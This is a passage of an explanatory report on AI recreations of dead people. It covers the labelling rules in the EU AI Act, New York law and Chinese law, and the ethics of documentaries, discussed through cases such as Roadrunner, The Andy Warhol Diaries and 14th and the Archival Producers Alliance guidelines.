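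Arbel and Lopez's nationwide survey found broad public support for memorials controlled by the family, according to the abstract in Illinois Lawyer Now (2025). This seems at first to conflict with the findings on Catherine's case, but there the customers were her friends, and her parents only allowed them to go ahead. Respondents may trust a family that makes and keeps a recreation more than one that approves somebody else's. In both surveys, people cared who was in charge, which is also the issue in many of the disputes over real recreations.

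Purpose and circumstances also matter. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports on interviews about memorial chatbots with members of the public in Guangdong, China, in October 2024. The researchers treated acceptance as conditional, and asked how it depended on how vulnerable the user was, why they were using the chatbot and how it represented the dead person. Such interviews can bring out the reasons behind people's views, but they do not measure how common each view is.

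Americans are much less divided about unauthorised copies in general. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* describes a survey in which only 3% strongly disagreed that people should be protected against unauthorised AI replicas of their voice and likeness. The question did not mention the dead, and respondents were probably thinking of themselves.

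Viewers can also object to a recreation that deceives nobody. Murphy and colleagues told participants which remakes were fake, then asked whether they would like software that let them recast films to their taste. Most were uncomfortable with the idea. They worried about disrespect for the original artists and about losing the shared experience of seeing the same film.

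## When does the law require a label?

Most of the laws described so far let heirs, relatives or rights holders complain about a recreation, but not viewers who mistake it for an old recording. The European Union, New York and China now have rules that require a label for the audience's benefit, even if the recreation was made with consent.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. Article 50(5) adds that the disclosure must be clear and must reach people by the time they first encounter the content. Article 50(1) covers chatbots separately.

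The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it reads these provisions in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them for the national authorities that will enforce it.

### Who has to label

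The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides to use an AI system and what to use it for. A studio remains the deployer when a freelance sound editor makes the clone on its behalf. An advertiser that orders a commercial and leaves the agency to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that people in the EU will see the result, and the European Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as foreseeing this. A Californian documentary company that streams its film worldwide therefore has to label it.

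Article 50(2) separately requires software suppliers to put a machine-readable mark in whatever their systems generate. A film-maker can't rely on that mark, because viewers can't see it.

The Act does not require people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes to label anything. The Commission counts deep fakes of household members as personal use, along with deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. On this reading, a fan who posts a deep fake of a dead singer performing a new song does not have to label it under the Act, however many people watch it. The fan would have to label it if the channel regularly earned money, because the Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional.

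This is a generous reading, because a fan's video can mislead as many strangers as a studio's. The Digital Services Act fills part of the gap by listing prominent markings on such videos among the steps that the largest platforms may take to reduce risks.

### Whether a dead person counts as "existing"

The Act's definition of a deep fake covers pictures, sound and video made or altered with AI, if they resemble "existing persons", or existing things, places or events, and people would wrongly take them for authentic or truthful. The Commission rejects a literal reading of "existing persons" that might leave out the dead. In its view, the content need only resemble someone who exists, could exist or "could have plausibly existed", and it lists digital replicas of deceased actors among the uses likely to mislead an audience.

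This interpretation fits the rule's purpose but stretches its wording, because by the same reasoning an entirely invented face would resemble an existing person. A court could reject that reasoning and still include the dead by taking "existing" to mean real rather than fictional.

The Commission also separates authenticity from truthfulness. Content is authentic if it comes from where it seems to come from, and truthful if what it conveys is correct. When a clone of a dead novelist's voice reads a letter she really wrote, the words are truthful, but the film still needs a label because viewers may think they are hearing a recording of her.

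The duty applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive, unlike California's rule for documentaries. The Commission expects deployers to consider everyone likely to see the content, including children, elderly people and those who know little about AI, rather than an average viewer. It says that misleading one of these groups may be enough to trigger the duty. A director could hardly argue that the audience would notice a good voice clone, because listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment often mistook clones for the real speaker.

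Minor technical changes do not create a deep fake. A film-maker can remove hiss from an old interview, correct its colours or turn a historical photograph into a cartoon without a label. Widening archive footage by having AI fill in the edges is harder to classify. The Commission treats an extended background in a product advertisement as trivial, but thinks substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may mislead. Widened footage in a history documentary seems closer to the news photograph, and viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment found such footage the hardest to detect.

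The Commission does not require labels on deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026, but it encourages people who hold or distribute them to add labels. A company that cloned a voice in July 2026 for a documentary due out in 2027 could therefore leave the label off.

Written imitations fall under a different rule, which applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under this article, a newspaper that met both conditions could print an AI-written column on tax policy in the style of a dead columnist without mentioning AI. A cloned voice reading the same column would need a label, because human review does not exempt a deep fake.

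### Fiction, satire and documentaries

Article 50(4) sets a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes that are part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The maker must still disclose that the work contains AI-made material, but in a way that does not spoil its display or enjoyment. The Commission's examples of such works include cinema and streaming films with digital replicas of dead actors.

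The audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, where it appears and what people expect there. Purely informative or commercial content, such as news reporting, does not qualify. The Commission accepts that a documentary or an advertisement may be evidently creative, depending on the facts. But if a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail", and the ordinary labelling duty applies.

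Most documentaries are both artistic and informative, so defending an unlabelled voice clone as an artistic choice will usually fail. The lighter labelling rule might still cover a mock documentary in which a dead comedian reviews his own funeral, because nobody would watch it for information.

Biographical dramas are harder to classify. A film about a real singer informs people about her life, and many viewers will believe what they see in it. A strict reading of the Commission's sentence about mixed works would therefore require the ordinary label. However, the Commission defines fictional works as those with an imaginary but lifelike setting, and its examples extend to replicas of dead people who weren't actors. A drama that audiences recognise as a drama probably qualifies for the lighter rule, but a programme that cuts between archive interviews and recreated ones probably doesn't.

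The Commission does not explain what happens when creative and commercial purposes mix, as in a three-minute love story that is also an airline advertisement. It lists a video of a celebrity influencer in an advertisement as a deep fake, and it says the lighter rule for creative works does not cover a teleshopping-style video that exists only to sell the product. An advertiser whose video has a real plot and characters would have a better argument for the lighter rule.

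### What the label must look like

The Act does not specify what form a label must take. Makers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Morais Leitão, reports that the Commission concluded on 8 July that the code adequately covers the legal duties, and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed this the next day. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show by other means that their labels comply.

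The main element of a visible label must be the capital letters "AI". The code provides three free icons. The first adds the word "generated", for content made entirely with AI, and the second adds "modified", for content that AI has partly changed. The third has only the letters, so makers can add their own explanation. The European Commission reports that people in tests in several member states noticed and understood icons better when they included a word such as "modified".

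In ordinary cases, signatories must place the label on the picture itself, where viewers can see it without clicking anything. It must appear at the beginning of the video, then at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption, such as a commercial break. The code encourages signatories to show the label during the artificial passage but does not require it. This seems the wrong priority for a long documentary, because a general warning made participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment doubt genuine footage.

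For audio-only deep fakes, the code requires a short, plain-language spoken disclaimer at the beginning, with reminders in longer pieces where appropriate. If a screen is available, the "AI" label must appear there too, so a signatory who uses a cloned voice in a film should provide both the disclaimer and the label. Signatories may replace the spoken words with a distinctive sound, but only if they explain to the public what the sound means.

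For evidently artistic works, the label may appear beside the video, in the programme notes or in the credits. A cinema can put it on the ticket or in a leaflet. The code also mentions end credits, but this is hard to reconcile with its requirement that viewers see the disclosure no later than the deep fake, so opening credits would be safer for a studio.

The label only shows that something is artificial. The code's drafters state that it is not meant to help people decide whether to believe the content. The same icon would appear over a cloned voice reading a real letter and over one making an invented confession. The code does encourage signatories to explain what AI has changed, so a film-maker could add "voice recreated, words from her letters".

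National authorities enforce the duty and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities. The dead singer's daughter probably could not stop a harmless new love song in Germany, but she could complain there that it had no label. Signatories to the code acknowledge that labelling does not release them from any duty to obtain consent.

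### One sentence in four settings

Suppose an actress who died in 2015 once wrote to her sister, "I was never happier than in Lisbon." In October 2026, four people in the EU use the same software to make a clone of her voice speak the sentence. The table assumes that the companies involved have signed the code.

| Where the sentence appears | Who must label it | What the label involves |
|---|---|---|
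| A romantic drama in which a digital replica of her plays a retired spy | The studio, under the lighter rule for evident fiction | An "AI" label by the time viewers first see her, for example on the ticket, the streaming page or in the opening credits |
| A documentary in which the voice reads her letter over old photographs | The production company, under the ordinary rule | A spoken disclaimer where the clone begins and an "AI" label on the screen, shown again after commercial breaks |
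| An airline's television advertisement with views of Lisbon | The airline or its agency, whichever decided to use AI, under the ordinary rule | The same as for the documentary |
| A video that her great-nephew makes for a family reunion | Nobody | None, though the software supplier must still add its machine-readable mark |

If she had never written the sentence, the table would be the same, even though a documentary would mislead its viewers about her life as well.

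The documentary's narrator might introduce the passage by saying that AI has recreated the actress's voice. This would probably satisfy Article 50(5), which requires clear, timely disclosure but no particular symbol. A signatory to the code would also need to use the icon. A director who dislikes icons could choose not to sign the code and rely on the narrator, but would then have to justify that choice to the authorities.

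If the great-nephew posts his video on his personal account, the Commission would still exempt him. If a documentary-maker then includes the clip in her film, she may have no duty under Article 50(4) either, because she did not use the AI system herself. The Commission describes broadcasters who show other people's deep fakes in this way, but it strongly encourages them to keep existing labels and notes that other rules, such as broadcasting standards, may require one. The documentary's audience could therefore hear the cloned sentence without a label, although the AI Act would have required one if the documentary-maker had made the clone herself. She could not avoid the duty by asking the great-nephew to make the clone for her, because he would then be acting on behalf of her company.

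The answer would also be different if the family had paid a studio to make the reunion video, because the studio is a professional user and the private exemption would not protect it. The studio could still argue that the video is not a deep fake, because everyone at the reunion knows the actress is dead and the voice is a copy. That argument would fail for any guests who didn't know.

### New York's synthetic performer law

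The airline's advertisement would not need a label under New York's new law if viewers recognised the actress. The law, section 396-b of the General Business Law, took effect on 9 June 2026 and requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer they know an advertisement contains.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm, and intended to give the impression of a human performer who "is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". An AI recreation of a famous dead actor drinking tea in a commercial meets every part of this definition except the last, because viewers recognise him. The act therefore does not require the tea company to disclose that he is artificial.

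In New York, an advertisement that uses a dead personality's voice or likeness needs the rights holder's consent instead of a label. Section 50-f, which the state widened on the day Governor Hochul signed the labelling law, requires that consent, and the labelling law expressly leaves the requirement in place. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns clients that "A disclosure does not cure a consent problem."

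The two laws impose different duties depending on whether the advertiser has anyone to ask for consent. An advertiser must tell the audience when it uses an invented model, who has no heirs to ask. When it recreates a dead star, it must instead ask any heirs for consent, but it doesn't have to tell the audience. According to MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025), the stated reason for the labelling bill was that people need to be told that what they are viewing isn't real so they can separate fact from fiction. That reason applies equally to a dead actor, and perhaps more strongly, because viewers may trust a face they know.

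Some dead stars whom audiences may still recognise fall outside both laws. Protection under section 50-f has expired for an actor who died in Manhattan in 1980, for example, and neither statute would require an advertiser to get consent or add a label to use his replica. The general law against deceptive advertising would still apply.

The labelling law doesn't specify who must be able to recognise the performer. If a bank animates a photograph of a dead schoolteacher and has her praise its mortgages, only her family and former pupils will know who she is. If the test is whether general viewers would recognise her, the bank must label her as synthetic, but it doesn't need consent under section 50-f because her likeness had no commercial value.

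The statute's phrase "natural performer" may also not cover famous people who never performed. A dead president is recognisable, but perhaps not as a performer, in which case an advertisement with his replica would need a label. *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic, 2026) paraphrases the phrase as "natural person", and on that reading the advertisement would not need one. Croke Fairchild also reads the law as excluding recognisable real people in general. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* is more cautious, describing replicas of identifiable people as outside the law's "core" use.

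The law also exempts audio-only advertisements, so a radio commercial can use a synthetic voice without a notice. Trailers and other advertisements for films, documentaries and video games are exempt if they use the synthetic performer the same way the work does. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services aren't liable for running someone else's unlabelled advertisement.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the statute doesn't specify whether a violation is one advertisement or one showing. It also doesn't define "conspicuously". Both law firms suggest using the Federal Trade Commission's standard for consumer disclosures, which requires a notice to be close to the relevant content, easy to notice and not hidden in small print. By the end of August 2026, New York's attorney general had issued no guidance on the law, and Croke Fairchild knew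 of no major lawsuit against it.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules cover more of the people who handle a recreation. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require companies that provide AI services to add two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a notice on a video's opening screen or a spoken message in an audio clip. An implicit label is information in the file that identifies the content as synthetic and names the service that made it. The explicit label is compulsory for the kinds of service listed in China's earlier rules on synthetic media, and must remain in downloaded files.

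Video sites and other platforms must then check uploads for the implicit label. They mark a file that contains one as synthetic. If a file has no label but the user says it is AI-made, the platform warns that it may be synthetic. If the platform itself finds traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected synthetic content. These marks show viewers how strong the evidence is, which the EU's icons do not show.

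Anyone who posts AI-made content must also declare it. The measures make no exception for personal accounts or art, so fans in China who posted an avatar of a dead singer today would have to label it. The Commission's reading of EU law would exempt them. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the AI company may provide one once it has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The company must keep a record for at least six months.

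Enforcement has intensified during 2026, and the labelling requirements are one of the main causes, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration also consulted from 3 April to 6 May 2026 on draft rules for digital humans, the avatars that Chinese companies use for sales and customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The draft would require a prominent notice whenever a company uses a digital human. Mondaq expects that the notice would have to stay visible throughout a video, not only at the start.

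## What should a documentary tell its viewers?

Documentary-makers were arguing about cloned voices years before the EU's labelling duty took effect. Their argument depends on what viewers assume. When people hear a voice in a documentary, they usually assume that the person it sounds like was recorded saying those words. They also assume that a photograph or film clip dates from the time it appears to show.

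The Archival Producers Alliance is an organisation of researchers who find, check and license old material for documentaries. In its guidelines on generative AI, published in September 2024, the alliance describes an implicit promise to the audience that whatever a documentary presents as real should be real, even though the film has a point of view. Its directors wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2025) that disclosing the use of AI may be important in feature films but is clearly crucial in documentaries.

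This promise has never ruled out staging. Robert Flaherty, who made *Nanook of the North* (1922), had his Inuit subject hunt without the gun he normally used. In the 1960s, lighter cameras and sound recorders let crews follow events as they happened, and many film-makers came to regard staging as cheating. Errol Morris helped to make it respectable again with *The Thin Blue Line* (1988), about the murder of a Dallas police officer. He staged the shooting several times to follow conflicting accounts, and viewers could not mistake the scenes for footage of the crime because they contradict one another. By convention, actors may also read letters aloud. In Ken Burns's series *The Civil War* (1990), actors read what soldiers and politicians wrote, and viewers understand that they are hearing Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's words.

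Re-enactment became acceptable because it showed events that no camera had recorded and because viewers could tell that somebody was acting. Film-makers who hid the acting were criticised. *Mighty Times: The Children's March*, which won the Oscar for short documentary in 2005, drew complaints for mixing archive footage with staged scenes that looked just as old.

A voice clone also hides the acting, because viewers no longer hear an actor's recognisably different voice. The Archival Producers Alliance places AI material on a continuum with older re-creations but considers it riskier, because it often takes little time or money to make. A staged march needs extras and costumes, and many people on set know it isn't real, whereas one editor can clone a voice in an afternoon.

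### Roadrunner

Anthony Bourdain, an American chef, author and television presenter, died by suicide in June 2018. Morgan Neville's film about him, *Roadrunner*, opened in American cinemas on 16 July 2021. Neville built it around clips of Bourdain's voice, so that Bourdain seems to narrate his own life, according to The A.V. Club's *Anthony Bourdain documentary Roadrunner features a surprise AI recreation of his voice*. The clips came from television, radio, podcasts and audiobooks.

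Late in the film, the artist David Choe reads aloud an e-mail from his friend Bourdain. Partway through, Choe's voice fades into Bourdain's, and viewers hear the rest of the message in that voice: his life has gone bad although both men are successful, and he wants to know, "Are you happy?" According to the Pixel Envy blog post *‘Roadrunner’ Contains Undisclosed Generated Re-Creations of Anthony Bourdain’s Voice*, Helen Rosner, who interviewed Neville for *The New Yorker*, asked him how on earth he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own e-mail.

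Neville told Rosner that he had used an AI model of Bourdain's voice to speak three quotations that Bourdain never recorded. He identified one of them, the e-mail to Choe, only because a journalist asked about it, and he would not say which the other two were. According to WWNO (2021), he wanted the artificial lines to blend in with the real recordings so that audiences would never know the difference, and joked, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later."

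Rosner's article appeared the day before the film opened, after most critics had written their reviews. In The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, one of those critics described wondering why Bourdain would have gone into a recording booth to read a private e-mail, and whether Neville had reconstructed the sound from his large stock of audio. The critic felt duped on learning that he had. Ordinary viewers had little chance of recognizing the recreation if a professional who suspected it could not confirm it from the film.

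Neville also told *GQ* that he had used more than ten hours of recordings to make the model, and that he had asked Bourdain's widow and literary executor, who approved and felt that Bourdain "would have been cool with that", according to The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'*. Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, who had separated from him before his death, wrote on Twitter that she was certainly not the one who had said so. Neville then issued a statement that he had the blessing of Bourdain's estate and literary agent.

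These accounts can be partly reconciled. Busia denied having vouched for what Bourdain would have wanted, but she did not say that she had forbidden the clone or that nobody had consulted her. Still, Neville had offered her opinion as evidence of Bourdain's wishes, and she disowned it. That left Neville with approval from people who had authority over Bourdain's affairs.

UVA Today's *Parts Unknown* described a public divided over whether Neville should have notified viewers or the technique was within his artistic licence. His defenders could point out that he had invented no words. Bourdain had written the sentence, so viewers who believed Bourdain felt that way were right.

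But viewers also came to believe that Bourdain had said the words aloud for a recording. He wrote them privately to one friend, and a man who reads such a confession into a microphone wants other people to hear it. That is a significant error in a film that tries to understand a suicide. Viewers would also naturally listen to the pauses and tone of the question for signs of his state of mind, but neither was his.

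Neville did not need the clone of Bourdain's voice to convey the e-mail, because Choe was already reading it on screen and could have finished it. In 2024, TechCrunch reported that Neville was avoiding generative AI after the backlash. He recalled the clone as a "fun" way to keep Bourdain's voice going in the film. His remark that audiences would never know would be damaging in California today, because the state's exemption for documentaries does not cover makers who deliberately mislead viewers.

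### Warhol and Shackleton

Two later productions also used AI voices to speak words that dead people had written or dictated. A clone of the artist's voice narrates parts of Andrew Rossi's Netflix series *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022). The actor Bill Irwin read the lines, and the company Resemble AI made the clone. *Endurance* (2024), a National Geographic film by Elizabeth Chai Vasarhelyi, Jimmy Chin and Natalie Hewit, is about Ernest Shackleton's ship, which Antarctic ice crushed in 1915. The company Respeecher recreated the voices of Shackleton and several of his men, who seem to read from their own diaries.

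| | Source of the words | Permission | How viewers could learn of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadrunner* | A private e-mail and two other passages that Neville would not identify | Neville claimed approval from the widow and literary executor, and the widow disputed his account | From a magazine interview published the day before release |
| *The Andy Warhol Diaries* | Diaries that Warhol dictated by telephone | The Andy Warhol Foundation agreed | From a notice early in the first episode |
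| *Endurance* | The diaries of Shackleton and his crew | Only descendants or estates could speak for the men, who had all died long before | From the makers and Respeecher, who discussed the voices publicly |

Warhol's case is the easiest to defend. He created the foundation through his will, so he had chosen the body that agreed to the recreation, as Robin Williams chose his. He also once told an interviewer that he wanted to be a machine, which suggests that a synthetic voice would not have horrified him, though the remark isn't consent. He had spoken some version of the diary aloud to his friend Pat Hackett, who wrote it down and edited it for publication in 1989. Viewers who forgot the notice would mistake the recording for a real one, but Warhol had once said something close to those words.

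The notice about the clone also came near the start of the series, and the clone spoke throughout, so viewers did not have to guess which passages were artificial. Someone who began with the fourth episode could still miss the notice.

Permission means less for Shackleton, who died in 1922. His descendants can say whether the film offends them, but none of them could have discussed such things with him. Even if Californian law had applied to his voice, its 70 years of protection would have ended in 1992. The expedition's date also gives viewers a clue that the voice is not a recording, since the men had no tape recorder on the ice. But viewers could still suppose that an old sailor had read his diary for the radio, because some of Shackleton's men lived into the age of broadcasting. Shackleton himself recorded a short talk about an earlier expedition on a wax cylinder in 1909.

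A living subject can give a kind of permission that no estate can. Squire (2025), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, describes *On Top*, a documentary whose director, Haley Watson, wanted to use diary entries that its subject, Jaime, wrote before transitioning and starting hormones. Jaime recorded the entries, and Watson used software to recreate Jaime's earlier voice from old clips while keeping the inflections of the new reading. Jaime took part throughout and could have objected to a line that sounded wrong. In *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, Irwin supplied the performance, and nobody could ask Warhol whether it was right.

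### Moving photographs

Ava DuVernay's *14th*, which reached Netflix on 4 December 2026, extended the dispute from voices to pictures. The film is about the Fourteenth Amendment, which established the rights of formerly enslaved Americans in 1868, and uses AI to animate photographs of Black Americans from the decades after slavery. Some photographs gain an illusion of depth, which DuVernay compared to that of a stereoscope, a device for viewing two pictures side by side. In others, the people "blink, laugh, and fidget", according to a Decider report quoted in Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026).

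DuVernay defended the technique in an interview with *The Hollywood Reporter*, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026). She said her team had not fabricated a person, made an avatar or put words in anyone's mouth. She also said that the photographs were in the public domain, and that people had told her the animation brought them closer to that time in history, which was the aim.

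Many critics disliked the animated photographs in DuVernay's *14th*. Searles (2026), in *14th review*, wrote that the animation had no real narrative purpose and showed no respect for the "unique lives captured in those images". Sight and Sound's *14th review* (2026) called the photographs haunting in their own right and the animation a "questionable attempt to bring them to life". Adlakha (2026), in *‘14th’ Review*, wrote that the handling of archival images cast doubt on the film's artistic aims. The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026) called the effect ghoulish whether or not anyone had given permission, and suggested that DuVernay could have hired actors or relied on the still photographs. Another critic, quoted by Token Runner, objected that the people pictured cannot consent to having their faces made to blink and smile.

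DuVernay answers part of this. She is right that an animated photograph attributes no opinions to anyone, whereas a clone with a new script can. But a photograph's being in the public domain means only that copyright law lets anyone copy it without permission. It doesn't show what the person in the picture wanted. The software also has to invent how the people move.

Adding a smile to a portrait can contradict a choice the sitter made. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass sat for about 160 photographs and almost never smiled in them, and historians think he was deliberately countering the caricature of the cheerful slave. Other sitters may have had similar reasons, or may only have been holding still for a slow camera. A film-maker who doesn't know why a sitter looked serious has little basis for adding a smile.

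Finding someone to ask would be hard, because most people in such photographs died long ago and archives often cannot name them. A sensible approach, taken from the museum code described earlier, is to consult descendants or the community of origin where they are known. A historically Black college that holds a picture of its early students could at least say whether animating it would be welcome.

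The risk of deception is smaller than in *Roadrunner*. No film cameras existed during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War that ended in 1877, so anyone who knows this will realise the movement is artificial. An animated school photograph from 1905 is more likely to mislead, as are any of these pictures when children watch the film in class. By 28 October, Token Runner had found no review, trailer or press note that mentioned a label on the animated shots, and could not confirm whether the film had one. Critics knew about the AI partly because DuVernay discussed it at a festival press conference, which most Netflix subscribers will not have seen.

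Matthew Miele's *Vincent Price: What Keeps Us Alive* (2026), about the horror film actor, uses AI to create moving surroundings for old pictures and clips, such as theatres, beaches and home towns, but does not reanimate Price, according to The A.V. Club. It therefore does not need anyone's consent to recreate him. Viewers could still mistake an invented theatre for a place where he really performed, and a film-maker who wants to avoid that has to tell them it is invented.

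### What the Archival Producers Alliance asks for

Members of the alliance wrote their guidelines after noticing realistic synthetic images in historical films in 2023. *Archival Producers Alliance* (Howzell, 2024) reports that Stephanie Jenkins, a director of the alliance, had come across an archival picture that seemed wrong while working on a project. By the autumn of 2024, more than 30 North American production companies had endorsed the guidelines. They are advisory, and Debra McClutchy, a member of the alliance, told Keogan in *Work in Progress* that it wrote them to help people work out what suited their own production, not to set rules.

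The guidelines cover new material, and changes to old material that alter its meaning in a way likely to mislead the public. They do not cover minor retouching, restoration or sharpening. DuVernay's animation would be hard to classify as restoration, because the guidelines give converting a photograph into a moving image as an example of a misleading change. Such a conversion could suggest that a film camera was present at an event when there was none.

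The first of the four sections covers the value of primary sources, meaning material made at the time of the events. The alliance encourages film-makers to keep a picture's original form, including its shape and lack of colour, or tell the audience if they change it. Widening a photograph with AI may add people, buildings or empty space that were never there. The alliance also warns about bias, because most AI models were trained on an incomplete historical record. Archives have not digitised most of their physical film and sound.

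The same section warns that synthetic material may spread beyond a film and permanently confuse the historical record. For instance, someone who finds a clip of the e-mail scene online could mistake it for a real recording of Bourdain describing his unhappiness. Token Runner reports that the Auschwitz Memorial already has to warn the public about AI-made "historical photos" of the camp. A film-maker can label a scene in the film but can't control how other people cut and repost it.

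In the section on transparency, the alliance distinguishes between what film-makers tell one another and what they tell the audience. Within a production, it suggests temporary watermarks on AI material and a cue sheet, the kind of list that productions already keep for music. The sheet should record the following:

- the instructions given to the software, its version and terms of use, and the date
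- any recording or picture used as a reference, and its copyright status
- a description of each AI element and the time at which it appears in the film

These records matter because a documentary can take five or ten years to make, as Jenkins told Howzell, and the people working on one stage may never learn what was decided in the last. An editor who joins in the fourth year could mistake a cloned voice for an old recording, and the film would then mislead its audience without anyone intending it to.

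The guidelines "strongly advise" film-makers to make their use of AI clear to the audience, and suggest methods including captions, watermarks, a distinctive frame or colour, a spoken acknowledgement, text at the beginning or end, and a mention in trailers and press releases. The alliance asks for particular care when AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. *Roadrunner* is such a case because Bourdain never said the lines aloud. The alliance asks for similar care with invented scenes of real places, which would cover some of the theatres and beaches in the Price film.

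The third section recommends getting legal advice on subjects such as publicity rights, union contracts and insurance. Insurance may give the guidelines more force than their wording suggests. Patricia Aufderheide, a communications professor who advised the alliance, had earlier helped write a code on when documentary-makers may use copyrighted material without permission. Squire reports that insurers relied on that code to cover films with confidence. If insurers treat the AI guidelines the same way, producers who ignore them may find their films harder to insure, and distributors often want that insurance.

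The last section deals with simulated people. The alliance asks film-makers to consider four things before they alter or recreate a face, body or voice:

- whether they have made a reasonable search for real material showing the person at that time and place
- whether they have obtained consent, where appropriate and relevant, from the people simulated
- whether the simulation raises cultural sensitivities
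- whether it could damage the historical record

Neville might pass the first test, because no recording of Bourdain reading the e-mail existed. The second test is less useful for dead subjects. The alliance asks for extra care when a person "is unable to give informed consent", which must include the dead. But it does not specify who should speak for them, or what to do when a widow and an executor disagree. The phrase "where appropriate and relevant" also lets the director decide whether to ask anyone. The alliance's advice on disclosure is far more detailed than its advice on consent.

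Broadcasters' rules are more general. PBS, the American public broadcaster, requires enough transparency for viewers to judge whether a programme is trustworthy, according to PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. A guidance memo applies this and PBS's other existing principles to AI. An unlabelled clone would fail the transparency standard, because viewers who mistake it for a real recording can't judge its credibility. Netflix's public AI rules exclude documentaries, which the company tells producers receive "separate, specific guidance". Token Runner found no published version of that guidance that viewers of *14th* could compare the documentary with. The Archival Producers Alliance hoped that festivals, award organisations and funders would add its principles to their own criteria.

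### Labels, cards, styles and credits

A caption during the artificial passage informs viewers most precisely. In *Roadrunner*, the caption "Bourdain's e-mail to David Choe, read by an AI copy of his voice" would have made clear that Bourdain wrote the words but did not record them. A caption also stays with the scene in a trailer or classroom clip, unless someone crops the picture. It doesn't help viewers who are blind or looking away, so a cloned voice also needs a spoken notice. Choe could have given one before the cloned voice replaced his.

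Captions become tiresome when AI material appears in dozens of shots, as it may in *14th*. A film could instead put a small corner mark or a coloured border on every such shot and explain it once at the start. DuVernay could also have shown each untouched photograph for a few seconds before the AI animation began. Token Runner reports that Google's "Moving Archives", a project with the Harley-Davidson Museum, similarly lets online visitors switch between the original picture and the AI video.

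An opening card suits a production like *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, in which the clone speaks regularly and viewers can apply the notice to all of its narration. In *Roadrunner*, a card announcing that AI had produced some of Bourdain's lines would have cast doubt on every genuine recording, much as general warnings did in the deepfake experiments. The alliance also points out that viewers may miss the beginning, and advises against using an opening or closing notice as the only disclosure.

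A distinctive visual style is the nearest equivalent to the conventions of re-enactment. It can show viewers that they are watching something artificial without on-screen text, but only if the film-maker uses it consistently and viewers know what it means. The looped movements in *14th* are conspicuous enough to partly work this way, although DuVernay does not seem to have intended them as a signal. The A.V. Club complained that the AI scenes in the Price film have no consistent quality or colour, so viewers could not learn to recognise them.

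Style is a much less reliable way to signal a recreation in sound. Adding crackle to a cloned voice makes it sound more like an old tape. The change from Choe's voice to Bourdain's might have hinted at a reconstruction, but Rosner took it to mean that Neville had found a recording.

An end credit comes too late to inform most viewers, but it is useful to researchers, archivists and other film-makers, who may need to know years later where a piece of sound came from. The alliance suggests naming the software and its version, the person who made the material and the AI company. It would also be useful to name the source of the words and whoever gave permission. For *Roadrunner*, this would have required Neville to settle before release whose approval he had.

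### Whether a label spoils the film

Film-makers object that these notices interrupt the story. Rachel Antell, another of the alliance's directors, told Howzell that the alliance knew film-makers would not be keen to put a "generated by AI" watermark on a film, because it disrupts the story visually. To address this objection, the alliance suggests colour filters, frames and changes of picture shape.

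A coloured border only partly answers the objection that disclosure spoils an effect, because a director who wants the effect to be seamless will dislike the border too. The strength of that objection depends on the effect. If the aim is for viewers to feel close to someone by hearing a familiar voice, a notice need not prevent it. *The Andy Warhol Diaries* disclosed its voice clone early in the first episode and still received an Emmy nomination for best documentary series. If the scene works only because viewers think they are hearing a private tape, a notice does destroy the effect, but a documentary-maker has no right to an effect that depends on a false belief about the evidence.

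Documentaries already manipulate viewers in other ways, but this does little to excuse an unmarked clone. Defenders of seamless recreation can point out that music and editing shape what audiences feel, and that few people objected when Neville's team stitched together Bourdain's narration from different programmes. But each of those clips was a recording of something Bourdain had said. Careless cutting can also falsify what a person meant, and critics rightly complain when it does, which is a reason for film-makers to edit more carefully.

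A label may also make viewers doubt words the person really wrote, a drawback film-makers seldom mention. Naming the source of the words, as the suggested caption for Bourdain's e-mail does, should reduce that risk. Directors who still find a label too intrusive can have an actor or a friend of the dead person read the words, or show the letter on screen.

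## May anyone give the dead new words?

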